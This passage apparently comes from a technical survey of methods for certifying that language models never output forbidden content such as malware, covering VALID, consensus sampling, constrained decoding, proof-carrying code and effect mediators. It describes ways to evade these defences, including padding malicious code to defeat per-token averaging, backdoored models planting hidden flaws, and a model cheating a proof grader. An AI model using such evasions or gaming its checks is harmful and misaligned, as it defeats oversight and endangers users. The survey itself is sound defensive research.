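Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low 34% of the time, which makes a model look safer than it is. In most of the tests, p was the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single run to compute but covers only a small part of what a harmful answer could contain. The forecasts can alert a developer to risks that a test set of 1,000 prompts misses, but they can't rule out such risks, because the pattern may not hold just beyond the tested range.

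### Attackers choose their prompts

All these figures describe prompts drawn at random, and Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker looks for the prompt with the highest p and sends it. Even if BEAVER had certified all 300 sampled insecure-code prompts as safe, the Clopper-Pearson interval would still allow up to 1.2% of the distribution, or about 50 of its 4,096 prompts, to be risky, and an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also write prompts that aren't in the distribution.

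An average over prompts does imply a limit for each prompt, but a weak one. If the distribution produces a particular prompt x with probability w, then x contributes w × p(x) to the average, and the other prompts contribute nothing negative. Therefore

p(x) ≤ average / w.

If a million prompts are equally likely and the average chance of a forbidden output is one in a million, the bound on the chance for a given prompt x is p(x) ≤ 1, which rules nothing out. One prompt could produce malware every time while the others never do.

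To catch a model that behaves well only during tests, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible prompt some probability. By the formula, if all prompts of exactly 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 are equally likely, the average must be below about 10⁻⁹³ to show that p is at most 0.001 for each of them. Wu and Hilton could check estimates only down to 10⁻⁹.

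## A bound that holds for every prompt, using a narrow reference model

If an attacker chooses the prompt, a useful bound has to hold for every prompt. Most certificates for language models cover less. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies an answer only for changes of limited size to a given prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) covers text that an attacker adds to a request, but it assumes that changing at least a certain number of characters in that text nearly always makes the attack fail. Developers have to use sample attacks to estimate how often such changes work.

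*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) proves a bound that holds for every possible prompt. It is meant for cases such as a company chatbot that should stay on one subject, such as health. F contains off-topic answers that could do harm or that someone might want to extract, such as advice on tax fraud. F can leave out pointless sentences, since nobody needs protection from them.

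The basic certificate guarantees that the system writes a particular answer y with probability at most ε, whatever the prompt. A domain certificate gives one ε that holds for each answer in F.

### How VALID works

The method, called VALID, uses two language models. L is a large general model. G, the guide, is a small model that the developers train from scratch on permitted text only. For a prompt x, VALID does the following:

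1. L generates an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. VALID computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives y after the prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives y without any prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) is at most kN, VALID returns y. Otherwise it goes back to step 1. After T failed attempts it abstains.

The developers choose k and T. With k = 2, an answer passes if L's probability is, on average, at most four times the guide's per token. The limit grows with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities also grows with N. For example, if L gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05, the ratio doubles with every token, so any fixed limit would reject good answers once they were long enough.

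To derive the bound, consider one attempt and one particular answer y. L generates y with probability L(y|x). If y fails the test, VALID doesn't return it, so the probability of returning it is 0. If y passes, rearranging the test gives L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). In both cases, one attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the complete system M satisfies

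M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. An attacker can search for a prompt that makes L more likely to write y, but such a prompt also raises the ratio in the test, and VALID rejects y whenever the ratio exceeds the limit.

Suppose N = 50, k = 2 and T = 1, and the guide gives the tokens of y a geometric mean probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 0.01⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the bound is about 10⁻⁷⁰. If a prompt made L certain to write y, the logarithm in the test would be 332, above the limit of 100.

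Each token multiplies this bound by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so short answers get much weaker bounds. For five tokens, the bound is about 10⁻⁷. If the guide's average probability were above 0.25, the factor would exceed 1 and the bound would be vacuous at any length.

The company could avoid all this by using the guide alone, but small models trained on little text perform badly. On an artificial sorting task, Emde and colleagues found that a model like the guide produced valid output for 60% to 67% of prompts, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

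### One forbidden answer and all forbidden answers

A bound of 10⁻⁷⁰ applies to only one exact string. Changing a variable name in a malicious program produces another string with its own bound. The user wants to know the probability of getting any string in F, which requires adding up the bounds for all of them.

Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable, because the number of strings in F grows exponentially with string length and nobody can describe F precisely. They instead use the largest bound for any single string, and they compute it over a finite collection of off-topic answers rather than all of F. A string outside the collection may have a weaker bound than any string in it.

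In one example from Emde and colleagues, a reader could easily mistake a bound on each string for a bound on the whole forbidden set. A company handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer from the forbidden set per year, so they advise it to certify ε ≈ 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, this limits each string to an average of about 0.3 appearances a year. But if the set holds 1,000 strings, the bounds together allow up to about 315 forbidden answers a year on average.

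They don't put their theorem into the sum, but the result follows in one line. Let F_N be the set of forbidden strings with N tokens, and G(F_N) the total probability that the guide writes any of them. Adding the bound over all these strings gives

M(F_N|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N).

This bound is vacuous unless G(F_N) is below 2^(−kN)/T, which is about 10⁻³⁰ in the example. Even a guide that wrote a forbidden answer only once in a trillion attempts would exceed this threshold by a factor of about 10¹⁸.

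A cleverer proof wouldn't help without further knowledge about L. Suppose that each of the 50 positions has 25 interchangeable tokens and that every combination of them is forbidden, which makes 25⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, forbidden strings. Suppose also that the guide gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.01, and that on some prompt L gives each a probability of 0.04. The ratio is then exactly 4 per token, so every one of these strings passes the test. The system writes a forbidden answer every time, even though the probability of each particular string is only about 10⁻⁷⁰, as the theorem guarantees.

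The guide could still meet the requirement if F is very unlike its training text. In the example, it would have to give a total probability of less than 0.25 per token, on average, to the continuations that keep an answer in F. Checking this is simpler than checking L because the guide takes no prompt and so has only one distribution of answers, which means the methods for bounding a single prompt apply to it. But establishing a bound of 10⁻³⁰ by counting samples would take more than 10³⁰ answers from the guide, none of them forbidden.

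The theorem also implies that greedy decoding makes the sum unnecessary. L then has only one answer per prompt, so with T = 1 the system returns any given string with probability 0 or 1, and a bound below 1 means the probability is 0. If every string in F has a bound below 1, the system never writes any of them. But L(y|x) now counts as 1, so the test becomes stricter and rejects every answer whose tokens have an average guide probability below 2^(−k). The guarantee also requires proof that every string in F falls below that level, which a finite sample of F can't provide.

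### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. All the guides use the architecture of GPT-2.

| Permitted subject | Large model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, other English sentences, Bible text |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | 109 million | News on other subjects, and the texts above |
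| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

They first set k so that VALID would refuse 10% of the permitted answers. In all three experiments, at least 95% of the off-topic samples then had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, the bound was typically about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer after its ordinary question. The factor was even larger in the other two experiments.

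A domain certificate depends on the worst string in the collection, so it is much weaker than these typical values. The medical system reached a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ while refusing 15% of the good answers. Short answers are part of the difficulty because some, such as "10 million people every year", could answer a question about either geography or a disease. Emde and colleagues removed such cases from the off-topic sample.

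The results were more uneven for answers that Llama-3-8B generated itself. When VALID refused 10% of good answers, the median bound on an off-topic answer was 10³³ times smaller than the probability Llama-3-8B gave that answer. But for a tenth of the answers, the bound was at least 10⁸ times larger than that probability, so for them it doesn't show any improvement on the model's ordinary behaviour. When VALID refused only 1% of good answers, even the median bound was 10¹⁰ times larger than the model's probability.

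A k that separates the subjects well can make the bound on the whole set useless. On the prepared medical samples, VALID separated the subjects best at k = 5.35, rejecting 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. But this k lets the ratio grow by a factor of about 41 per token. For answers of 50 tokens, the bound would be below 1 only if the guide gave the whole forbidden set a probability of less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸¹.

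Emde and colleagues measured how much VALID reduces usefulness on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. They counted a question as correct only if Llama-3-8B chose the right option and VALID would have accepted the reference answer written out in full. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training questions, so this benchmark suited it. On the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the system scored 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Even with a certificate of 1, which is vacuous, it scored only 37.1%. Many of these answers are worded differently from PubMedQA's, so the guide gives them low probabilities and VALID rejects them. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on similar questions would help considerably.

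Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the share of good answers refused when k was above 2, and it makes the bound only five times larger. Extra attempts don't help when L decodes greedily, because every attempt gives the same answer. A guide with 27 million parameters did clearly worse than one with 60 million, but one with 184 million was not consistently better than the 60-million-parameter guide.

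### A coding assistant

For a coding assistant, the developers would train the guide on permitted code and hope it gives malware a very low probability. But ransomware consists largely of the same parts as ordinary software, whereas film reviews differ from Shakespeare in almost every line. If the guide gave the tokens of a piece of ransomware an average probability of 0.3, then with k = 2 each token would multiply the bound by 1.2, making it vacuous even for that single string.

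Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that VALID can keep a model on topic but probably can't align it with what people want. The guide also evaluates an output without its prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax reports and a bad one to a question about showering, but G(y) is the same for both. G(y) is also the same for a remote-administration program whether a support desk or a thief asked for it.

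Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, the test also rejects some good code. A programmer may ask for a function that uses the names of her own files and database tables. L can copy these names from the prompt with a probability near 1, while the guide might give one of them a probability of 0.0001. That one token adds about 13 to the logarithm in the test, as much as the limit allows for six or seven tokens when k = 2.

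*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) is loosely comparable, though it deals with code that fails at its task rather than malware. In a test on short programming problems, a refusal rule based on how improbable the text was had to refuse over 80% of the tasks to keep failures within the chosen limit. The paper's own method had to refuse 30%.

An attacker can also exploit the test's averaging over the whole answer. Suppose a malicious passage of 50 tokens adds 6 per token to the logarithm. Alone it totals 300, and VALID with k = 2 rejects it because the limit is 100. If the attacker asks for the same passage inside 950 tokens of ordinary code that add 1 each, the total is 1,250 and the limit is 2,000, so the answer passes. Emde and colleagues describe a related attack, in which the prompt tells L to begin by repeating a string that the guide gives a high probability.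 They point out that the attacker would have to find such a string by trial and error, because the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities. However, an attacker could easily guess that ordinary code would work as padding.

The method works better for narrower assistants. If an assistant writes only database queries for sales reports, a reference model trained on such queries should assign very little probability to code that encrypts a disk. But for an assistant that narrow, developers can also write a grammar for the allowed queries and prevent the assistant from outputting anything else.

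### Related methods and successors

VALID adapts an anti-copying method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). The method compares a model with a safe one that never trained on the protected work. If the model's probability of giving each answer is at most 2^K times the safe model's, the same bound holds for any set of answers. K covers the whole answer, so the factor doesn't have to grow with length. With K = 20, if the safe model has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing a forbidden answer, the model's probability of producing one is at most about 0.001.

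However, the safe model also receives the prompt, so if a prompt contains a protected text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will probably do so too. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor for what its user pastes into it. This is a weakness for malware, because an attacker could paste in a half-finished malicious program and ask for the rest. Even for copyright, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can meet this type of condition and still enable verbatim copying.

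*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison at every token instead of rejecting finished answers. The method mixes the next-token probabilities of a risky model and a safe one. It stays as close to the risky model as it can within a budget that limits how far it may move from the safe one, and it saves any unused budget for later tokens. In tests on copyrighted novels, it removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the two models. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

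Their main guarantee limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the mixture's and the safe model's output probabilities, which is weaker than limiting every ratio. If the average may reach 50 bits, the mixture could still produce outputs from some set about half the time, even if the safe model does so with probability 10⁻³⁰. He and colleagues also prove a version that limits the largest ratio. In both versions the safe model receives the prompt, so the resulting bound on an output's probability depends on the prompt, unlike VALID's.

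*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the total probability of forbidden outputs without defining which outputs are forbidden. The method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but does not require identifying them. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer from it and computes the answer's probability under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. After R rejections, it abstains.

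For every prompt and every possible F, the chance of a forbidden answer is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models each plant a hidden security flaw with probability one in a million, and the third always plants one. With s = 2 and R = 10, the chance of a flaw is at most one in 100,000. The third model's code is rarely returned because the other two assign it a very low probability. The factor R doesn't grow with the length of the answer, which is a large advantage over 2^(kN).

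The bound is weak on any prompt where the safe models are themselves likely to produce forbidden output. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a back door hidden in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because many jailbreaks work on several models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also tries to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the decision.

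The algorithm also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same answers. In a test with 30 image prompts, where one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures, the algorithm never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. But two of the sources were the same image generator, so their probabilities were identical. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between separately developed language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. The algorithm could then abstain almost every time it is asked for a program of several hundred tokens.

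## Blocking forbidden outputs by restricting or checking what is generated

VALID and consensus sampling reject some answers before a user sees them, but they do this by comparing probabilities, so they can only limit how often a forbidden answer gets through. A checker that examines the answer itself can give a stronger guarantee.

Suppose a model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a checker reads y before anyone else does. If the checker accepts y, the system releases it. Otherwise the system releases a fixed refusal message. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an output in F, then

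for every x, the system releases either an accepted answer or the refusal message, and neither is in F.

This proof requires no assumptions about the model, which could have any number of parameters or come from a hostile developer, and the allowed set A can contain every prompt. Random sampling is no longer an obstacle, because the system releases each malicious program with probability zero even though the model still generates it with some positive probability.

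The hard part is then designing the checker. It must accept enough legitimate outputs to be useful, and it needs a more exact rule than "no malware". The three designs below use different kinds of rule: a restricted language, a policy the program provably meets, and a list of effects the program may have.

The checker must also examine everything the system outputs. If a coding assistant returns a checked program with an unchecked explanation, the explanation could contain a second program. The model must also be reachable only through the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that filters and constraints on generation don't work for models with public weights, because an adversary can remove these safeguards.

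### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding checks the output as the model generates it. At each step, the program that picks the next token excludes any that would break a formal rule.

Take an assistant that may only write database queries for sales reports. The grammar allows `SELECT`, a column, `FROM`, a table and a semicolon, in that order. The only columns are `total` and `month`, and the only tables are `sales` and `regions`. The model has written `SELECT total FROM`, and its vocabulary offers five next tokens:

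| Next token | Model's probability | Can the query still be completed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sales` | 0.45 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `staff` | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| `regions` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `;` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `DELETE` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The two remaining tokens had a total probability of 0.60, so the program divides each by 0.60 and samples from the result.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, prove by induction that any text the model finishes belongs to the language. The empty text can be extended to a valid query, each step adds only a token that keeps this possible, and the model may stop only when the query is complete. If the model runs out of time first, the system has to discard the unfinished text.

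Constrained decoding needs a tool that determines whether an unfinished program can still become a valid one. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it rejects every unfinished program. The check is fairly easy for a grammar but harder for a type system, the part of a programming language that stops a program from, for example, using a number where it needs text.

In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, a TypeScript program defines `num` as a number and the code so far ends with `parseInt(num`. The model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile because `parseInt` takes text. The type-constrained version searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and keeps that continuation while removing the faulty one.

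### What the constraint costs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on short programming tasks. About 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and the rest were type errors. Enforcing type rules during generation removed more than half of the compilation errors when the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The share of new programs that passed all their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took about 39% longer on one set of tasks and 52% longer on the other.

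These results come from a favourable set-up, in which the models first wrote each program freely and the researchers applied the constraint only if the program didn't compile. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same method to every program, with the same six models. In almost every comparison, fewer programs passed their tests than without any constraint. For Qwen2.5 32B at a low temperature, the share that passed on one set of tasks fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

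The main cause was that the tool rejects many valid programs. Without the constraint, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the tool would have rejected 982 of them (23%). One of these called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the tool doesn't support. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and could then only complete it as the name of an existing function, `isNaN`. The resulting program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated the same tokens until its time ran out.

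Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple configuration file format whose complete syntax a grammar can cover. They generated files without a grammar, with the complete grammar, and with a grammar that forbids the optional space before an equals sign. The table gives the percentage of files that matched the reference solution exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
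|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The forbidden space does not change what a file means, but without it the largest model nearly always hit its time or token limit. Training can reduce this problem. After Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B to write programs that the TypeScript tool accepts, the model passed its tests 77.6% of the time under the constraint, compared with 82.0% without it.

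If the system discards unfinished programs, these failures make it less useful but not less safe. A flaw in the tool is more serious. In the TypeScript tests, 0.69% of the constrained outputs were invalid for reasons other than a timeout. Mündler and colleagues' proof covers a small core language, which their tool extends to a large part of TypeScript. Showing that the tool never produces a forbidden output would require a proof about the code that actually runs.

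The protection also depends on which language the constraint enforces. A complete TypeScript grammar and type system would accept ransomware, because ransomware can be grammatical and type-correct. TypeScript's types don't record whether a function encrypts a disk or opens a network connection. The sales-query language has no instruction for either, and its queries can't read the `staff` table, but users can request only those few reports.

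Only whoever runs the model can add such a constraint. Mündler and colleagues note that commercial services return the chosen tokens but not the full list of probabilities, so the provider has to build in the constraint.

### Programs that come with a proof

For a general programming language, the system can require evidence about what each program does. George Necula proposed this in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code: an untrusted producer must supply a proof that its code satisfies the consumer's safety policy (*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, 2026).

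When a language model is the producer, the system's operator first writes the policy. The model then writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies the policy. A small checker verifies each step of the proof, and the system rejects the program if any step is invalid. As with Farkas vectors, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, even if the program is safe.

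Suppose the policy is that a program may write only inside the folder `photos`. The model writes a program that saves each picture in `photos/<year>`, using the year stored in the picture. The proof has to cover every possible value of that year. A damaged picture might contain `..` instead, which means "one folder up", and the program would then write outside `photos`. Whether this mistake was an accident or sabotage, the proof fails until the model adds a line that rejects anything other than four digits.

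A stronger policy describes everything the program should do, so it excludes even sabotage that the policy's author never thought of. For example, a payroll program might come with a proof that it makes exactly the payments on an approved list and has no other effect. An attacker who could run instructions through a back door could change a payment, which would violate the specification. The proof therefore rules out such back doors, and the specification doesn't need to mention them or any other method of attack.

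Without the words "and has no other effect", a proof could cover only the payments, and the program could still send the list to a stranger. A system that lets the requester choose the specification needs a second policy that the requester can't change. Otherwise, someone who wants ransomware could specify a program that encrypts every file on a disk, and a model could write it with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

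### How often models can supply the proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, and on 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. They succeeded on 27% in Lean, where the author has to write out much more of the proof.

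Success rates have since risen. On Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a proof success rate of 4.9% for OpenAI's o3. According to *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of the Verina tasks when it could use Lean's tools, and 72.0% when it also planned the program and the proof together. Some solutions that agents find on such benchmarks are correct but impractical because they would take exponential time to run. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built around a language model, that verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in an established Dafny benchmark.

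Larger software is harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 43 real software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications, and asked AI agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. A checker that demands a complete proof would have refused the other 16. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight projects, although it was often still writing proofs when it reached the 90-minute limit.

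Models can do very well when the code already exists and they only have to write the proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports success rates between 17% and 94% on Rust systems, depending on the model. However, human experts had broken the difficult proofs into smaller steps. Without those steps, even the best models succeeded far less often or needed much more time and money.

All these benchmarks test whether a program does its job correctly. Proving that a program never opens a network connection is usually much simpler, so models should succeed at it more often, but none of these figures measures how often they do.

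### When "verified" means little

A verifier can accept most programs without checking that they return the right answer. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had checked properties of these programs such as whether they would eventually stop, but not whether they returned the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The other 3.4% had a different postcondition, which may still have been meaningful.

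Requiring programs to refer to the specification isn't enough either, because the specification may be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues' own system, in which a model also writes the specifications, rejects programs that don't refer to the specification. Yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

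This problem is smaller for a security policy that people write once and apply to every program, because the model can't weaken it. Similarly, in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a person states the goal and reviews the specifications, while AI agents write all the code and proofs. Nobody reviews the code, and the project accepts it only because a proof assistant or a verified checker has accepted it.

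The model may also try to cheat the checker. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% as cheating. Ye and colleagues had anticipated several ways to cheat. Their grader copies only the model's permitted edits into a fresh version of the project, so the model can't alter the specifications, and it rejects proofs that rest on assumptions the model has added. It also looks for code that lets a proof refer to one version of a function while the computer runs another. This last check relies partly on a language-model judge, which isn't a sound checker. A system meant to guarantee that a forbidden output never occurs would have to ban the language feature that allows such substitutions.

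Even a genuine proof covers only a mathematical description of the program. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, list what must be true before the proof protects a real machine: the description of the hardware is accurate, the compiler is correct, and the program that runs is the one that was proved. If one of these assumptions is false, the failure can't be detected from the proof.

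### Restricting what a program can do

Hu and colleagues therefore propose to leave the generated program unverified and prevent it from acting directly. The program can only request effects, such as writing to a disk or sending data. A small trusted program, the mediator, checks each request and carries it out only if the specification allows it. F is now a set of effects instead of a set of texts, and the property is that no program the model writes causes an effect in F.

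Their main example is a device driver, the software through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. Suppose the operating system wants to write the contents of a memory area B to blocks 100 to 107 of a disk. The steps are as follows:

1. The mediator passes the request to the generated driver and keeps its own copy.
2. The driver looks up which places in the disk's queue are free and proposes a command.
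3. The mediator compares the command with its copy of the request.
4. If they agree, the mediator sends the command to the disk and records the result. Otherwise it rejects the command, and nothing reaches the disk.

If the driver proposes to write to block 200 instead, the write would overwrite someone's data. A system that checks only permissions would allow it, because 200 is a valid block and the driver is allowed to use B. The mediator rejects it because the request was for block 100.

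The same approach prevents some of the harm that malware does. Ransomware has to replace or delete the victim's files. If the mediator lets a program read a folder but write only new files to another one, no program can destroy the originals, so the mediator doesn't need to tell ransomware from a faulty backup tool. The mediator can also use facts that a program's text doesn't contain. For example, a mediator on a laptop can require the owner's approval before a remote-administration program starts, which lets the owner allow the support desk's copy and block a thief's.

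The mediator must check requests at a level where their meaning is clear, such as "create this folder". Hu and colleagues explain that the same low-level disk write could be part of creating a folder, renaming one or corrupting it. A mediator that received only such writes would have to reconstruct the whole file system to interpret them. Each effect must also have a known list of possible outcomes, and the program must not be able to change anything outside itself without going through the mediator, for example by writing to memory it shares with another program.

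If these conditions hold and the specification and mediator are correct, every sequence of effects is one the specification allows. Hu and colleagues say this guarantee does not cover a hostile driver that refuses to work, always chooses the worst permitted option, or leaks information through the timing of its requests. Their position paper includes no implementation or measurements, so nobody yet knows how much the mediator would slow a driver down.

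Untrusted code is already commonly confined in a less ambitious way. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system whose network driver was developed with help from Anthropic's Claude and has no proof. The driver runs inside a compartment enforced by seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The proofs for the rest of the system don't depend on the driver, but they do depend on the compartments being set up correctly. Setup mistakes can have serious consequences, as in Anthropic's PyPI incident, which a misconfigured test environment made possible.

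The restrictions also affect legitimate programs. A cleanup tool has to delete files and an email program has to use the network, so the mediator must either block them or grant them more permissions. Each added permission would also let a malicious program that has it do more. If the mediator asks the owner every time, the owner may approve requests without reading them.

Finally, the protection covers only machines that have a mediator. A user who can read the program's text can copy it to a computer without one. Restricted execution suits an AI agent whose programs run immediately on the operator's own machines, but it doesn't establish that the agent never writes malware.

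### Theoretical limits on filters

Many products use a simpler method, a separate filter that checks prompts or answers and is meant to block only the harmful ones. Two groups of researchers have proved limits on what such filters can do.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) show that no algorithm can correctly classify every text by its meaning, for reasons close to Rice's theorem. They also prove that a filter that checks only the text can't guarantee that no forbidden content gets through, if the model is good enough at following instructions and the user can process the answer further. Finally, they argue that someone can assemble a harmful result from separately harmless answers, such as ransomware from its four parts.

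The second result, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), is that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper also proves a related result for filters on outputs. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The theorems establish that such models exist, but don't show that any particular product's filter fails. They do rule out a general method for making any model safe by adding a small, fast filter.

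*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a broader but less convincing claim, that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove. The unprovable statement in its argument is that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than a given length. A filter can block the prompt without proving this. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful one through, so it is a counterexample to the claim.

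The results of Glukhov, Ball and their colleagues limit filters that must accept harmless text. They don't rule out a sound checker, which may reject as much harmless text as necessary, as the same useless filter shows. The results do apply directly to the topic gates described earlier, which have to sort prompts by meaning.

They affect constrained decoding when the language it enforces allows free text. A TypeScript program can contain any comments or quotations, so a proof that the program belongs to the language doesn't guarantee anything about what a reader could learn from it. The sales-query language allows no free text, and with 2 columns and 2 tables it contains exactly four queries, so someone can read them all.

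Proof-carrying programs keep their guarantee about what happens when they run, because the checker checks a proof rather than interpreting the text. The guarantee doesn't cover what a person might do after reading the code. Restricted execution is the least affected of the three. Its mediator compares each requested effect with a rule rather than judging text, and the two theorems don't limit how well it can make that comparison.
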